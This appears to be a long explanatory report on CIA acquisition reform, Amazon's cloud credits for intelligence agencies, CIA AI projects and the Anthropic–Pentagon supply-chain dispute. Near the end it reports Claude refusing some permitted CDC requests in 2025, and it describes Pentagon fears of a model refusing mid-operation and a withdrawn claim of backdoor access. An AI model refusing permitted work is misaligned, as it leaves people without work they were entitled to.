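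Even a signed agreement depends on the government's budget calendar. Tammy Griffith, a senior acquisition official at the National Security Agency (NSA), explained the problem at the conference where Fragogiannis spoke. Software companies generally want payment for a full year, but when Congress has not passed a budget by October 1, agencies run on temporary funding that may cover only weeks or months. The NSA therefore moved some awards to January, when it is more likely to have money for the whole year. The CIA also depends on annual appropriations and presumably has the same problem, which faster reviews cannot solve.

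### Security approval and use

The firm now has a contract, but nobody is allowed to run its product on the agency's networks yet. Security specialists first have to find out what the software connects to, who can see the data, how it receives updates and what an attacker could do with a flaw in it. They usually find problems, and the company fixes what it can. An official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and grants or refuses the authority to operate.

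This assessment used to add at least nine months after the purchase, according to Ratcliffe. During that time, the firm could be supporting a product that no one at the CIA was using. The framework includes "a streamlined IT authorization process", but the agency has not explained what it streamlined. It could save time without lowering its standards by starting the assessment during contract negotiations, or by accepting another intelligence agency's earlier tests. It could also test less, and outsiders cannot tell which of these changes it has made.

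Once the software is approved, technicians still have to connect it to the CIA's data and to the classified cloud services where the agency does much of its computing. If the product contains a general-purpose AI model, the supplier and the agency also have to agree on what officers may do with it. Analysts then need training and a reason to change their habits. The CIA has given no figures on this last step, and its published measures of success count purchases regardless of how many officers use the product.

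### What the six months cover

Officials and reporters have described the improvement in several ways, and the figures do not quite match.

| Account | Before | Now | What the figures concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratcliffe | Up to 24 months, plus at least nine for security | A goal of six months for most purchases | "Acquisitions" |
| Fragogiannis | Two to three years | Six months on average | "Acquisition timeline" |
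| Amazon | 12 to 24 months | Under six months | "Acquisition timelines" |
| The Record | Nearly three years | Roughly six months | Adopting new technology |

Ratcliffe's two figures add up to 33 months, slightly less than the "three years or more" that he said the process often took. He called the 24 months an average but also said "as long as", which may mean that the time varied with the kind of technology. This would help explain why Amazon, whose executives hosted the speech, gave a range starting at 12 months. Amazon's range leaves out the nine months of security assessment. Fragogiannis's range seems to run from two years for the purchase alone to three for the entire process.

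How much faster the process becomes depends on whether the new six-month figure includes the security assessment. If it does, the audio firm would have its software running on CIA networks in six months instead of 33. If the six months cover only the purchase and the assessment still takes nine more, the total would be 15 months. That would still be a reduction of about 55 percent, but the firm would have to survive more than twice as long before anyone used its product as it would if the assessment were included.

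Ratcliffe's goal for "acquisitions" seems more likely to cover only the purchase of a technology than to include its security assessment, though the CIA has never said so directly. In the speech, he set the goal a few sentences after separating the time "to acquire" a technology from the time for its security assessment. The best evidence that the goal includes the assessment is the February announcement, in which the CIA promised to shorten the whole process, from defining a requirement to receiving operating authority. The Record also understood Ratcliffe to be comparing six months with nearly three years.

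Fragogiannis also went further than Ratcliffe's goal, describing six months as the average the agency had already reached. Both statements could be true even if the most difficult purchases were as slow as ever. If the agency bought 300 simple licences that took one month each and 100 complicated systems that took 21 months each, the average would be six months, and three quarters of the purchases would have met Ratcliffe's goal. The audio firm's new product, which would handle secret recordings, would probably be among the 100 slow purchases.

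The framework was also announced only 141 days before the June speech, so any purchase that began after the announcement and was complete by the speech had taken less than five months. Slower purchases were still under way, so the results could not include them. A fair test would take all the purchases that began in a given month, such as March 2026, and count how many had an authority to operate a year later.

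### Nearly 400 acquisitions

Ratcliffe also said the CIA had completed nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, which would previously have taken several years. That is about 67 a month. If "several" means three, the CIA used to complete about 11 a month, a sixth of its current rate.

He gave no earlier count for comparison, and long waits do not show that the CIA was completing fewer purchases. An agency can work on many purchases at once. If it started 67 every month and each took three years, it would still finish 67 a month after the first three years. Shorter waits help the companies and officers concerned, but they do not necessarily mean more purchases. To show that the number had risen, the CIA would have to say how many it completed in the first half of 2025 or 2024.

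To interpret the count of acquisitions, readers would also need to know whether it includes renewals of existing licences. Dividing one large purchase into several small ones would raise the count without giving officers anything extra. Because the six months began before the CIA announced the framework, some of the purchases may have been completing the old two-year process.

The figure of 400 purchases shows that the CIA was buying a substantial amount of technology in the first half of 2026, and the agency is unlikely to have invented it. But it is much weaker evidence for the framework than the waiting times would be if the CIA defined them properly. The count of 350 new vendors in 2024 is more informative in one respect, because it concerns companies that were new to the agency. Ratcliffe did not say how many of the 400 purchases came from first-time suppliers.

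### Fewer reviews, weaker security?

One worry is that if the CIA buys faster, it will let dangerous software onto its secret networks. Such software could expose the names of people who spy for the United States, so one bad purchase could do more harm than many slow ones. Fragogiannis's remark about operating in the gray and Ratcliffe's promise to take "smart risks" will not ease this worry.

The reviews Fragogiannis described were acquisition reviews, which mostly cover whether the agency needs a product, chose it fairly and is paying a reasonable price. The CIA could drop half of them without making the technical assessment less strict. Delay also creates security risks, because an agency that waits three years for new software keeps running the old software, which may have known flaws that the supplier has lost interest in fixing.

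Long checks before approval also give less protection than they seem to. In 2020, Russian hackers reached several US government departments through an update to SolarWinds, a network management program that those departments had been using for years. An assessment examines one version of a product, but a supplier may release a new version every week. A shorter first assessment followed by continuous monitoring could therefore be safer than nine months of tests and then little attention. The CIA has not described what its streamlined process still requires, so it is unknown whether the agency has taken this approach. The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community's Acquisition Revolution*, an opinion article broadly in favour of the reform, argues that speed alone will not make it succeed and that security has to be part of a product's design. It also warns that ambitious announcements in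 Washington often meet entrenched processes.

### Large firms and small ones

Another objection is that buying quickly favours existing contractors. A big contractor already has secure buildings, employees with security clearances, and contracts to which an official can add an order in days. If managers tell buying officials to finish a purchase within six months, the officials' safest choice is often a supplier they know. All four companies that Ratcliffe named in June were very large.

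Slow buying hurts small firms most. Amazon can wait 33 months for a decision, but a small company with enough cash for 18 months would run out of money before the CIA started using its product. The Cipher Brief article reports that many startups with relevant technology found the old process so slow and opaque that they gave up. When the framework came out, Ellis, the deputy director, said the CIA wanted partners "from startups to industry leaders". The prototype competitions suit companies that have a product but no experience with government contracts.

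The framework probably helps small firms that have already found a customer inside the agency. It does less for those that haven't, because getting noticed is still the hardest part. The CIA could show whether newcomers were benefiting, without naming any companies, by publishing the share of its purchases that went to first-time suppliers.

### Ratcliffe's former AI holdings

Ratcliffe had business ties to the AI industry before he became director. The Intercept's *Democrats Are Worried About John Ratcliffe's Role in the 2020 Election* (2025) reports, based on the financial disclosures he filed for his confirmation, that he received stock options for serving on three companies' advisory boards between leaving government in 2021 and his nomination. Latent AI makes software that it says can speed up the Navy's detection of underwater threats. Arctop had a military contract to decode the brain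 activity of Air Force cadets during simulations. Shield AI develops software for flying drones and aircraft without a pilot.

In a letter to a CIA ethics official on January 14, 2025, Ratcliffe promised to sell any stock he still had in these companies. He also promised to stay out of decisions that could affect them unless he got a written waiver. Latent AI's chief executive, Jags Kandasamy, told The Intercept that his company had not sought contracts with the CIA, and that Ratcliffe had given it general strategic advice without contacting Congress or the executive branch on its behalf.

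Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises officials' ties to business, argued that someone with such ties may become more optimistic about AI than a neutral person would be. He also argued that a CIA contract is valuable to an AI company as marketing as well as for the money. However, he called the arrangement standard, and The Intercept noted that intelligence leaders under Democratic presidents had followed similar careers.

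Ratcliffe's promise to sell his holdings and recuse himself deals reasonably well with the narrow danger that he might steer a contract to a company in which he owned shares. Delegation also helps a little, since fewer individual purchases should reach him. Hauser's point about judgement is harder to answer, because a recusal covers only decisions about particular companies, while the Acquisition Framework benefits the whole industry. But Ratcliffe could be enthusiastic about AI without a financial motive, as many officials without stock options are and as the CIA was before he arrived. No public evidence connects any of the three companies to a purchase under the framework, but the CIA's contracts are secret, so such evidence would be unlikely to surface.

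### Who can check

Most federal agencies report their contracts to public databases, where a journalist or a losing bidder can see who won and for how much. The CIA's contracts and budget are largely secret because foreign intelligence services would learn how the agency works from a list of its purchases. The 1949 act lets the director account for some confidential spending with only a signed certificate. Checking the spending therefore falls mainly to the agency's inspector general and to the House and Senate intelligence committees, which can see classified figures.

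Congress has pushed for much of what Ratcliffe announced. Its December 2022 intelligence authorisation act widened the intelligence agencies' power to use other-transaction agreements, almost two years before the CIA made its first award. The act also required the Director of National Intelligence to plan for "offices of commercial integration" to help companies seeking contracts with the agencies. These sound much like the Office of Corporate Partnerships. Neither congressional intelligence committee appears to have published an assessment of the CIA's framework or of the new office. Legislators who wanted faster buying may be inclined to welcome the results, but they are the only people outside the executive branch who can ask what the 400 acquisitions were.

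A criminal case from the framework's first months shows why someone should ask. Michigan Public's *Ex-CIA official charged with stealing millions of dollars in gold bars* (2026) reports that in May 2026 federal authorities charged David Rush, a former senior CIA official, with theft of public money. They accuse him of keeping gold bars worth more than $40 million at his home. Investigators say he asked for the gold and a large amount of foreign currency as work expenses between November 2025 and March 2026. The Signal's *FBI* (2026) reported that the government granted his requests and later could find no records of what happened to the gold or the currency.

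The case does not involve software, and the CIA presumably handles requests for gold under different rules from technology purchases. But if the allegations are true, one official obtained a fortune through internal approvals while the agency was arguing that it had too many of them. The controls did not fail altogether, since investigators noticed and made an arrest. An auditor of software contracts would have a harder task, because a licence that nobody needed is harder to recognise than missing gold.

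## Amazon's cloud programme for the intelligence agencies

At the June summit, Amazon announced the IC Accelerated Modernization Framework (ICAMF), which offers intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving computer systems from their own buildings to Amazon's cloud. The offer is the only part of the cooperation with a named company, a sum and an end date.

A cloud provider rents out computing power and storage from its own large data centres, so customers pay for what they use instead of buying servers. Agencies move to the cloud one workload at a time. A workload is a program and its data, such as a search tool and the reports it searches. Amazon says many of the intelligence agencies' workloads have not yet moved.

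The offer is open to all 18 agencies of the Intelligence Community (IC). Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) reported that Amazon proposed it after making a similar deal for civilian agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that earlier deal in August 2025 under its OneGov programme. The deal offered up to $1 billion in credits for cloud services, modernisation and training through the end of 2028 (GSA, 2025). Dave Levy, who then ran Amazon's public-sector cloud business, said of the intelligence offer, "It's like GSA OneGov, but for the IC."

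The $1 billion in credits comes to about $13 million per agency per year if spread evenly over 18 agencies and 52 months. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence. The credits could therefore significantly help individual projects but could not pay for rebuilding the agencies' computer systems.

### How the credits work

Credits reduce an agency's later bills for Amazon's services, so the agency can't use them to hire programmers or pay another supplier. Amazon summed up the offer as "migrate qualified workloads to AWS, receive credits", but did not define "qualified". A system that now runs on an agency's own servers presumably qualifies, and one built in Amazon's cloud from the start presumably doesn't. It is less clear whether an agency could earn credits by moving a system from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's.

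It is also unclear how Amazon calculates the size of a credit. David Appel, an Amazon vice president, told Washington Technology in a statement that the credits were "based on post-migration value". He may have meant the amount an agency spends with Amazon after the move, or the amount it saves. Spending seems more likely, because Amazon knows what it bills an agency but can't see the agency's classified budget.

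The trade publication Channel Dive reported that agencies earn the credits by reaching migration milestones, not by signing contracts. Amazon already does this in three smaller programmes for defence and science agencies, and AWS's *Government Accelerator Initiatives* lists the rules. An agency with an existing contract certifies that it has reached certain milestones, and Amazon adds the credits to the agency's account the following month. If ICAMF works the same way, an agency has to pay for at least part of its migration before it gets any credits.

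Moving an old system is expensive because engineers have to find out what the program depends on, rewrite some of it, copy the data, and run the old and new versions side by side until they trust the new one. Amazon described ICAMF as "designed to eliminate the migration costs" that have kept some workloads where they are. The terms seem a little less generous in *AWS Seeks to Remove the Friction Around Government AI Adoption*, an analysis by Bellamkonda, Winslow and Wuescher for the research firm Info-Tech. It reports that Amazon will share the migration costs, which leaves agencies paying part of them, and will cover engineering work until an agency's most critical workloads are in use.

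It is also uncertain how firmly the CIA has committed itself. The confirmation that Amazon attributed to Ratcliffe does not appear in his prepared text, and other trade reports add little support: Channel Dive attributed the statement to the company, and GovConWire relied on an article by Levy. Even if Ratcliffe did promise on stage to use the credits, that would have committed the CIA to little, since it already has a contract with Amazon and can decide later which systems to move.

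### An example with invented figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency spends $10 million a year running an old records system on its own servers. Amazon would charge $8 million a year to host the system, and the move would cost the agency a one-time $5 million. Amazon gives the agency a $4 million credit, which the agency uses up in the first year.

| Cost in $ million (invented) | Stay on own servers | Move without a credit | Move with a credit |
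|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| Each later year | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Five years in total | 50 | 45 | 41 |

Without the credit, moving costs $3 million more than staying in the first year. Officials with a tight annual budget might refuse to move, even though the agency would recover the extra cost during the third year. With the credit, moving saves $1 million in the first year. The credit has no effect after that, and the agency pays Amazon $8 million a year. The agency saves $9 million over five years, including $5 million from cheaper hosting that it would have saved without the credit.

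The later fees matter more than the credit. If Amazon's fees rose to $11 million a year starting in the third year, because of higher prices or more use by analysts than planned, the five-year cost would be $50 million, the same as keeping the agency's old servers, assuming they could have handled the work. The agency would probably have switched those servers off by then.

### Why Amazon would pay

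In the original example, Amazon gives up $4 million and bills $40 million over five years. The credit also costs Amazon less than its face value, because it provides the credit as computing power, which it normally sells at a profit.

Levy told Washington Technology that the civilian deal had attracted new agencies and led existing customers to modernise faster. He gave no figures and had an interest in making the deal sound successful. But Amazon offered a second billion less than eleven months after the first, so it presumably liked the results.

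Amazon also has new capacity to fill. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing infrastructure for US government customers. This would add 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, slightly more than the output of a typical large nuclear reactor. Only part of it would serve intelligence agencies, because the plan covers Amazon's cloud for ordinary government work as well as its clouds for secret and top-secret data.

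The $1 billion in credits that Amazon mentions alongside its planned $50 billion investment is a discount for agencies. The $50 billion pays for buildings and machines that Amazon will own and rent out, and it needs customers to earn the money back. Even if agencies claimed every credit, the discount would equal 2 percent of the planned investment. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Amazon has since gone further and plans to work with the chip maker Nvidia on federal AI data centres with 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing.

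### The contracts of 2013 and 2020

Amazon has sold cloud services to the CIA since 2013, when it beat IBM to a contract known as C2S. *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2013), the judge's opinion in the dispute that followed, describes the CIA's request for a "custom clone" of an established provider's public cloud. The provider would build the copy, install it on government premises and run it for the intelligence agencies.

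The CIA chose Amazon over IBM on February 14, 2013. It put Amazon's price at $148 million and IBM's at $94 million, but rated Amazon's technology higher. *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, gives one reason for the higher rating. In its final proposal, IBM seemed to say that its existing cloud could not automatically add computing power when a customer's own programs needed it.

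IBM protested to GAO and partly won. GAO found that the CIA had not compared prices for one test scenario on a common basis, and that it had relaxed a rule about computer viruses for Amazon alone. Amazon then sued to stop a new round of bidding. Judge Wheeler ruled for Amazon in October 2013 because he thought IBM had no chance of winning and had apparently priced the scenario to give itself grounds for a protest, and the CIA kept its contract with Amazon.

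The C2S contract set a maximum of $600 million for its first ordering period and guaranteed Amazon at least $25 million. News reports usually describe it as a $600 million contract, but the agencies' actual spending is not public.

By 2019 the CIA wanted more than one cloud supplier. In a market survey, it told companies it hoped to "reduce the disadvantages associated with using a single cloud service provider" (Route Fifty, *CIA maps out multivendor cloud for intelligence community*, 2019). In November 2020 it awarded the Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) contract to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, which compete for individual jobs called task orders (Nextgov, *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract*, 2020). C2E runs for 15 years, and earlier CIA documents had estimated its value at "tens of billions" of dollars (Washington Technology, *CIA makes awards for intelligence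 community's next massive cloud contract*, 2020).

Amazon began with a large advantage because it was then the only one of the five companies approved to host top-secret data. Microsoft opened its own top-secret cloud in 2021.

Amazon now offers its credits through C2E, the "existing AWS contract". The CIA brought in five suppliers so that they would compete, and credits let Amazon compete on price. The others can respond with their own discounts. Google and Oracle had made similar arrangements in the civilian market before Amazon did, and GSA's deal with Amazon was non-exclusive, according to Washington Technology's *GSA, Amazon sign onto new centralized cloud pact* (2025).

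### Keeping a cloud off the internet

Most of Amazon's customers reach its computers over the public internet, but the company runs separate regions for classified work, each a group of data centres in one part of the country. The top-secret regions are "air-gapped", which, as Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021) explains, means they are shut off from the rest of the internet.

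Agencies connect to the top-secret cloud from their own networks over dedicated lines, and US citizens with security clearances support it around the clock, according to AWS. Software companies that want to offer products there need a secure place to work from. Westway, an AWS partner, provides accredited facilities that are already connected, so a small company might not have to build its own.

According to AWS, Amazon opened its first region for top-secret data in 2014, a region for secret data in 2017 and a second top-secret region in 2021. The second top-secret region is more than 1,000 miles from the first, which is in northern Virginia, so a disaster in one place should not stop both. Amazon opened a second secret region in October 2025, in the western United States (AWS, 2025).

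Technicians have to check new software and carry it across the air gap, so classified clouds tend to get new products later than commercial ones. An air gap also does little against insiders. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, copied documents from classified networks that had no connection to the internet.

### The data sprint

Moving a badly organised database to the cloud does not organise it. The data sprint that Ratcliffe announced is a separate effort to deal with this problem. The CIA will standardise its data, connect more of its collections with each other and train officers to use the new tools. Ratcliffe gave no deadline or budget for the sprint and did not connect it with Amazon's credits.

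With common formats, every CIA office writes dates the same way and uses the same identifier for each person. The databases also use the same names for the same kinds of information, so an analyst can search all of them at once. Otherwise, one office might write "03/04/26" for March 4 while another uses it for April 3, and a program that compares travel records with meetings may put a man in the wrong city. If one office spells a Libyan name Qadhafi and another spells it Gaddafi, an analyst who searches for the first spelling may miss half the reports.

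This tedious work is still necessary with AI. A language model can usually recognise two spellings of the same name, but an AI tool for a large archive normally starts with a search that picks out a few documents for the model to read, and the model can't use a report that the search missed. It also can't reliably tell a confirmed report from a rumour, or a current address from an old one, unless someone has recorded the difference.

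Labels showing who may read a document matter even more at the CIA. An AI tool with access to everything could reveal a spy's identity to an officer who has no need to know it. If every document uses the same labelling system, the tool can filter out those the officer may not read before they reach the model.

According to GovCIO Media's *5 Takeaways from AWS Summit 2026*, Walton Cheung of the Army Corps of Engineers said at the summit that agencies could not get the full value of AI without first investing in good data and modern infrastructure. Stephen Bieda of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration described new directives on how his agency collects and prepares environmental data for AI.

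The CIA keeps its databases separate partly for security, so that an officer who betrays the agency can take only the data he has access to. A successful data sprint would make the collections more useful to honest officers, but also to traitors unless the CIA tightens its control over access at the same time.

### Dependence on one supplier

Amazon presents ICAMF as a way out of "rigid vendor lock-in", where a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense. This is partly right, because an agency with its own servers may depend on one manufacturer for spare parts and on a few programmers close to retirement who still understand the code. It also has to buy enough hardware for its busiest day.

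But the agency can become just as dependent on Amazon. The extent depends on which services it rents, and the 2013 contract already included two kinds. In the first, as GAO described it, the provider looks after the network, storage and servers, and the agency manages everything from the operating system upwards. In the second, the agency manages only its applications and data. This saves it a lot of work, but its programmers may build the applications around tools that only Amazon offers. The agency would then have to rewrite those applications before moving to Google or Microsoft, and security officials would have to assess them again. ICAMF rewards agencies for moving to Amazon, but the announced terms include no help for agencies that want to leave.

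Bellamkonda and colleagues thought that Amazon's programmes made switching to its cloud so cheap that it "starts to look like the fast path". They saw this as a reason to look closely at Google, Microsoft and Oracle too, and advised agencies to compare Amazon's promised savings with at least one competing offer. They explicitly warned about lock-in with another Amazon programme, which places Amazon engineers in customers' teams. The warning also applies to some extent to ICAMF, if Amazon's engineers do much of the moving and the agency's staff never learn how the new system works.

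Amazon's competitors have long argued that agencies should use several cloud suppliers. When Google won its place on C2E in 2020, it told Nextgov that a contract with several suppliers meant agencies "aren't locked into any single vendor". Google wanted some of Amazon's business, but the CIA had given much the same reason a year earlier. *The Mission-Ready Cloud*, a report from the Hudson Institute think tank, also favoured several suppliers, so that officials could choose the best one for each mission. Even at an Amazon event in June, Sonia Patel, the British government's chief technology officer, said that her government's policy was to use several cloud providers.

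An agency that uses several clouds needs staff who know each of them, and data spread across several clouds is harder to search than data in one. The CIA seems to have expected these difficulties. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Competing Single-Award Cloud Integration Contract* describes the CIA's plan to hire a go-between to help agencies use all five C2E suppliers.

On balance, the critics have the better argument about lock-in, but that is not a reason to refuse the credits, because the CIA has relied on Amazon for over a decade and one more discounted workload changes little. The risk is that agencies rush to move many systems before October 2030 and choose Amazon for the first-year saving without asking what it would cost to leave. They could ask for that figure before signing a task order, and occasionally test whether a copy of the system runs elsewhere. The data sprint might also help,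 because data in common formats is easier to move to another supplier.

No agency appears to have announced a move under ICAMF by early December 2026. Five months is a short time to move a classified system, and the agencies may never disclose that they have used the credits. Channel Dive considered it an open question whether the offer would change the agencies' behaviour, because they first have to reach the milestones. Levy, who announced the programme, left Amazon for Google in August (Konkel, 2026, *Amazon Web Services' Dave Levy departs for Google*).

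## AI models at the CIA and who sets the terms of use

An agency that moves its data to a cloud can also run AI models on that data there. The CIA has described its use of AI only in outline, mostly in an April 2026 speech by Deputy Director Ellis. According to Defense One, he said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in its history.

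### Projects, coworkers and agents

The agency uses AI to translate foreign languages and sort large data sets, among other things. An officer with thousands of hours of recorded conversations in Persian can have a model translate them roughly and put those about missile factories at the top of a list. A linguist then checks the important passages and an analyst decides what they mean, but the recordings at the bottom of the list may go unheard.

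How much this matters depends on error rates, which the CIA has not published. If 100 of a million messages were important, a model that flagged 95 of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would give analysts about 10,100 messages to read. That would save them a lot of work, but fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages would be important, and analysts would never see the five important ones the model missed.

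The figure of 300 projects is about as hard to interpret as Ratcliffe's 400 acquisitions, because a project could be a trial with three users or a tool that thousands of officers use every day. The CIA also has not disclosed the subject of the AI-generated report, who read it or how much of it an analyst rewrote. Drawing new conclusions from raw intelligence would be a much larger step for a model than summarising reports that humans had already checked.

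Ellis also said that within a couple of years the CIA would build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms. Simple News Channel (2026), a blog that reposted a press report on the speech, quotes him describing "a kind of classified version of generative AI" for basic tasks. The coworkers would help draft key judgments, edit text, point out trends and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, its rules for sound analysis.

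Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", which is hard to reconcile with the first of those tasks. Key judgments are the main conclusions at the front of an intelligence assessment, and a busy official may read nothing else. Writing them means deciding whether an attack is "likely" or "very likely" and which doubts to mention. An analyst can reject a machine's draft, but people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. Checking drafts against standards seems a safer use, because if the software flags a paragraph as having no source, the analyst can immediately see whether that is right.

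Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Agents are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. An agent might search several databases, compare a target's travel with known meetings and draft a request for more information. The officer would set the task and review the result. Errors can accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps is right 98 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the result is right only about 82 percent of the time. Ellis called the future system an "autonomous mission partner" and said that human beings would make "key decisions", but he did not specify which ones.

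GovCIO Media & Research reports that Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, has described a new fourth part of the agency's AI strategy, which directly supports its core missions. The earlier parts included understanding adversaries' AI and improving internal operations. The core missions include covert action and counterintelligence, where mistakes are especially dangerous and the CIA is least likely to explain what it does.

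Neither Ellis nor Ratcliffe said which companies' models the CIA uses, how accurate they are on its work or how it tests them. The agency has good reason to keep some of this secret, since an adversary who knew which model it used could look for ways to deceive that model. Publishing an overall error rate for translation would reveal much less.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies an AI model can attach conditions to its use. In early 2026 a disagreement over two such conditions led the Pentagon to declare Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk.

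*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the best public account of how this happened. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

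In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate.

The Pentagon had become worried about depending on Anthropic. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, explained why on a podcast (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). After the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the software refused to work in the next operation.

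On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, PBS reported, but the Pentagon got six months because it had built Claude into military systems.

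Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's article that draws on a court opinion.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the California case, Judge Lin (2026) granted the company a preliminary injunction on March 26. It restored the situation that had existed before the president's order but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. The two courts' main rulings came within a month of each other.

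| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly all claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Central finding | The government had punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

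In California, the government at first argued that Anthropic might have backdoor access to Claude after delivery. It later backed away from this and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Judge Lin found that hard to believe, because the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the designation and told the company "we are very close here". Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that Claude was essential to national security.

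That evidence makes a real fear of sabotage look unlikely. Judge Lin said explicitly that the Pentagon could still choose its own supplier, so it didn't have to keep buying from a company whose conditions it disliked. The California case was about what more the government could do, such as forbidding defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

The appeals court's decision nevertheless lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors run for it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the judges for relying on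 a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the September decision may not be final.

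### Does the CIA use Anthropic's newer models?

During the litigation, several agencies wanted Mythos, the Anthropic model that had worried intelligence officials in April because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on April 16 that the White House and the company were discussing terms. Three days later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency already had a preview version. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products were dangerous.

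Government access to Mythos was unstable. On June 23, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the NSA could no longer use the newer version. Two weeks later, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, was scanning government code with Mythos. In August the California court noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

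There appears to be no public report that the CIA uses Mythos, or that it has tried and failed to get it, although the agency would have an obvious use for the model because its Center for Cyber Intelligence looks for weaknesses in foreign systems.

It is also unclear whether the CIA used older versions of Claude. The California order mentions "intelligence and defense agencies" but does not name the CIA in that passage. Ma writes that Claude was until recently the only AI model authorised for classified settings, which would make it a likely choice. However, Microsoft said in 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated top-secret cloud for intelligence agencies, so the CIA may have had an alternative.

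The September ruling concerns the Pentagon's systems, and the CIA is not part of the Pentagon, so the ruling does not settle what the CIA may buy. The president's February order covered every federal agency, but the California court found it unlawful. The CIA may therefore have more legal freedom than the Pentagon to use Claude, although a director whom the president can fire might hesitate to use it.

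### Several suppliers

In his April speech, Ellis said that "the whims of a single company" must not limit what the CIA does with AI, and that the agency wanted to buy from several suppliers. He did not name Anthropic, but the dispute was six weeks old, and nearly everyone in the audience must have recognized the reference.

Having several suppliers protects the CIA if one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or withdraws a model. The agency can also give the same documents to two models and have an analyst look closely where they disagree. This check is limited because models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes. Each additional model needs its own security assessment and tests, and officers have to learn how each one tends to fail.

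Diversification also shifts bargaining power to the agency. It may have to accept a restriction it dislikes from a sole supplier, but if it has five it can move the work to whichever company objects least. The Pentagon has come close to that position. On May 1 it announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks for "any lawful use". Michael had said in March that he wanted "all of them" on the same terms because he needed redundancy.

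However, Ellis's word "whims" is unfair to Anthropic. The company had two written restrictions, held to them through months of negotiation and explained its reasons. A sudden refusal in the middle of an operation would be a whim. The Pentagon feared this, but the California court found that Anthropic had no technical means to cause it.

### Who should decide what is allowed?

The government argues that in a democracy the elected president and Congress decide how the country defends itself, and nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could forbid whatever it disapproved of, a few executives would be making part of national security policy, and one of them might someday object to something the country badly needed. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

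The practical worry about refusals also has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), presumably because questions about dangerous germs can look like early work on a biological weapon. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers, so the refusals are weaker evidence about intelligence work than the government's lawyers suggested.

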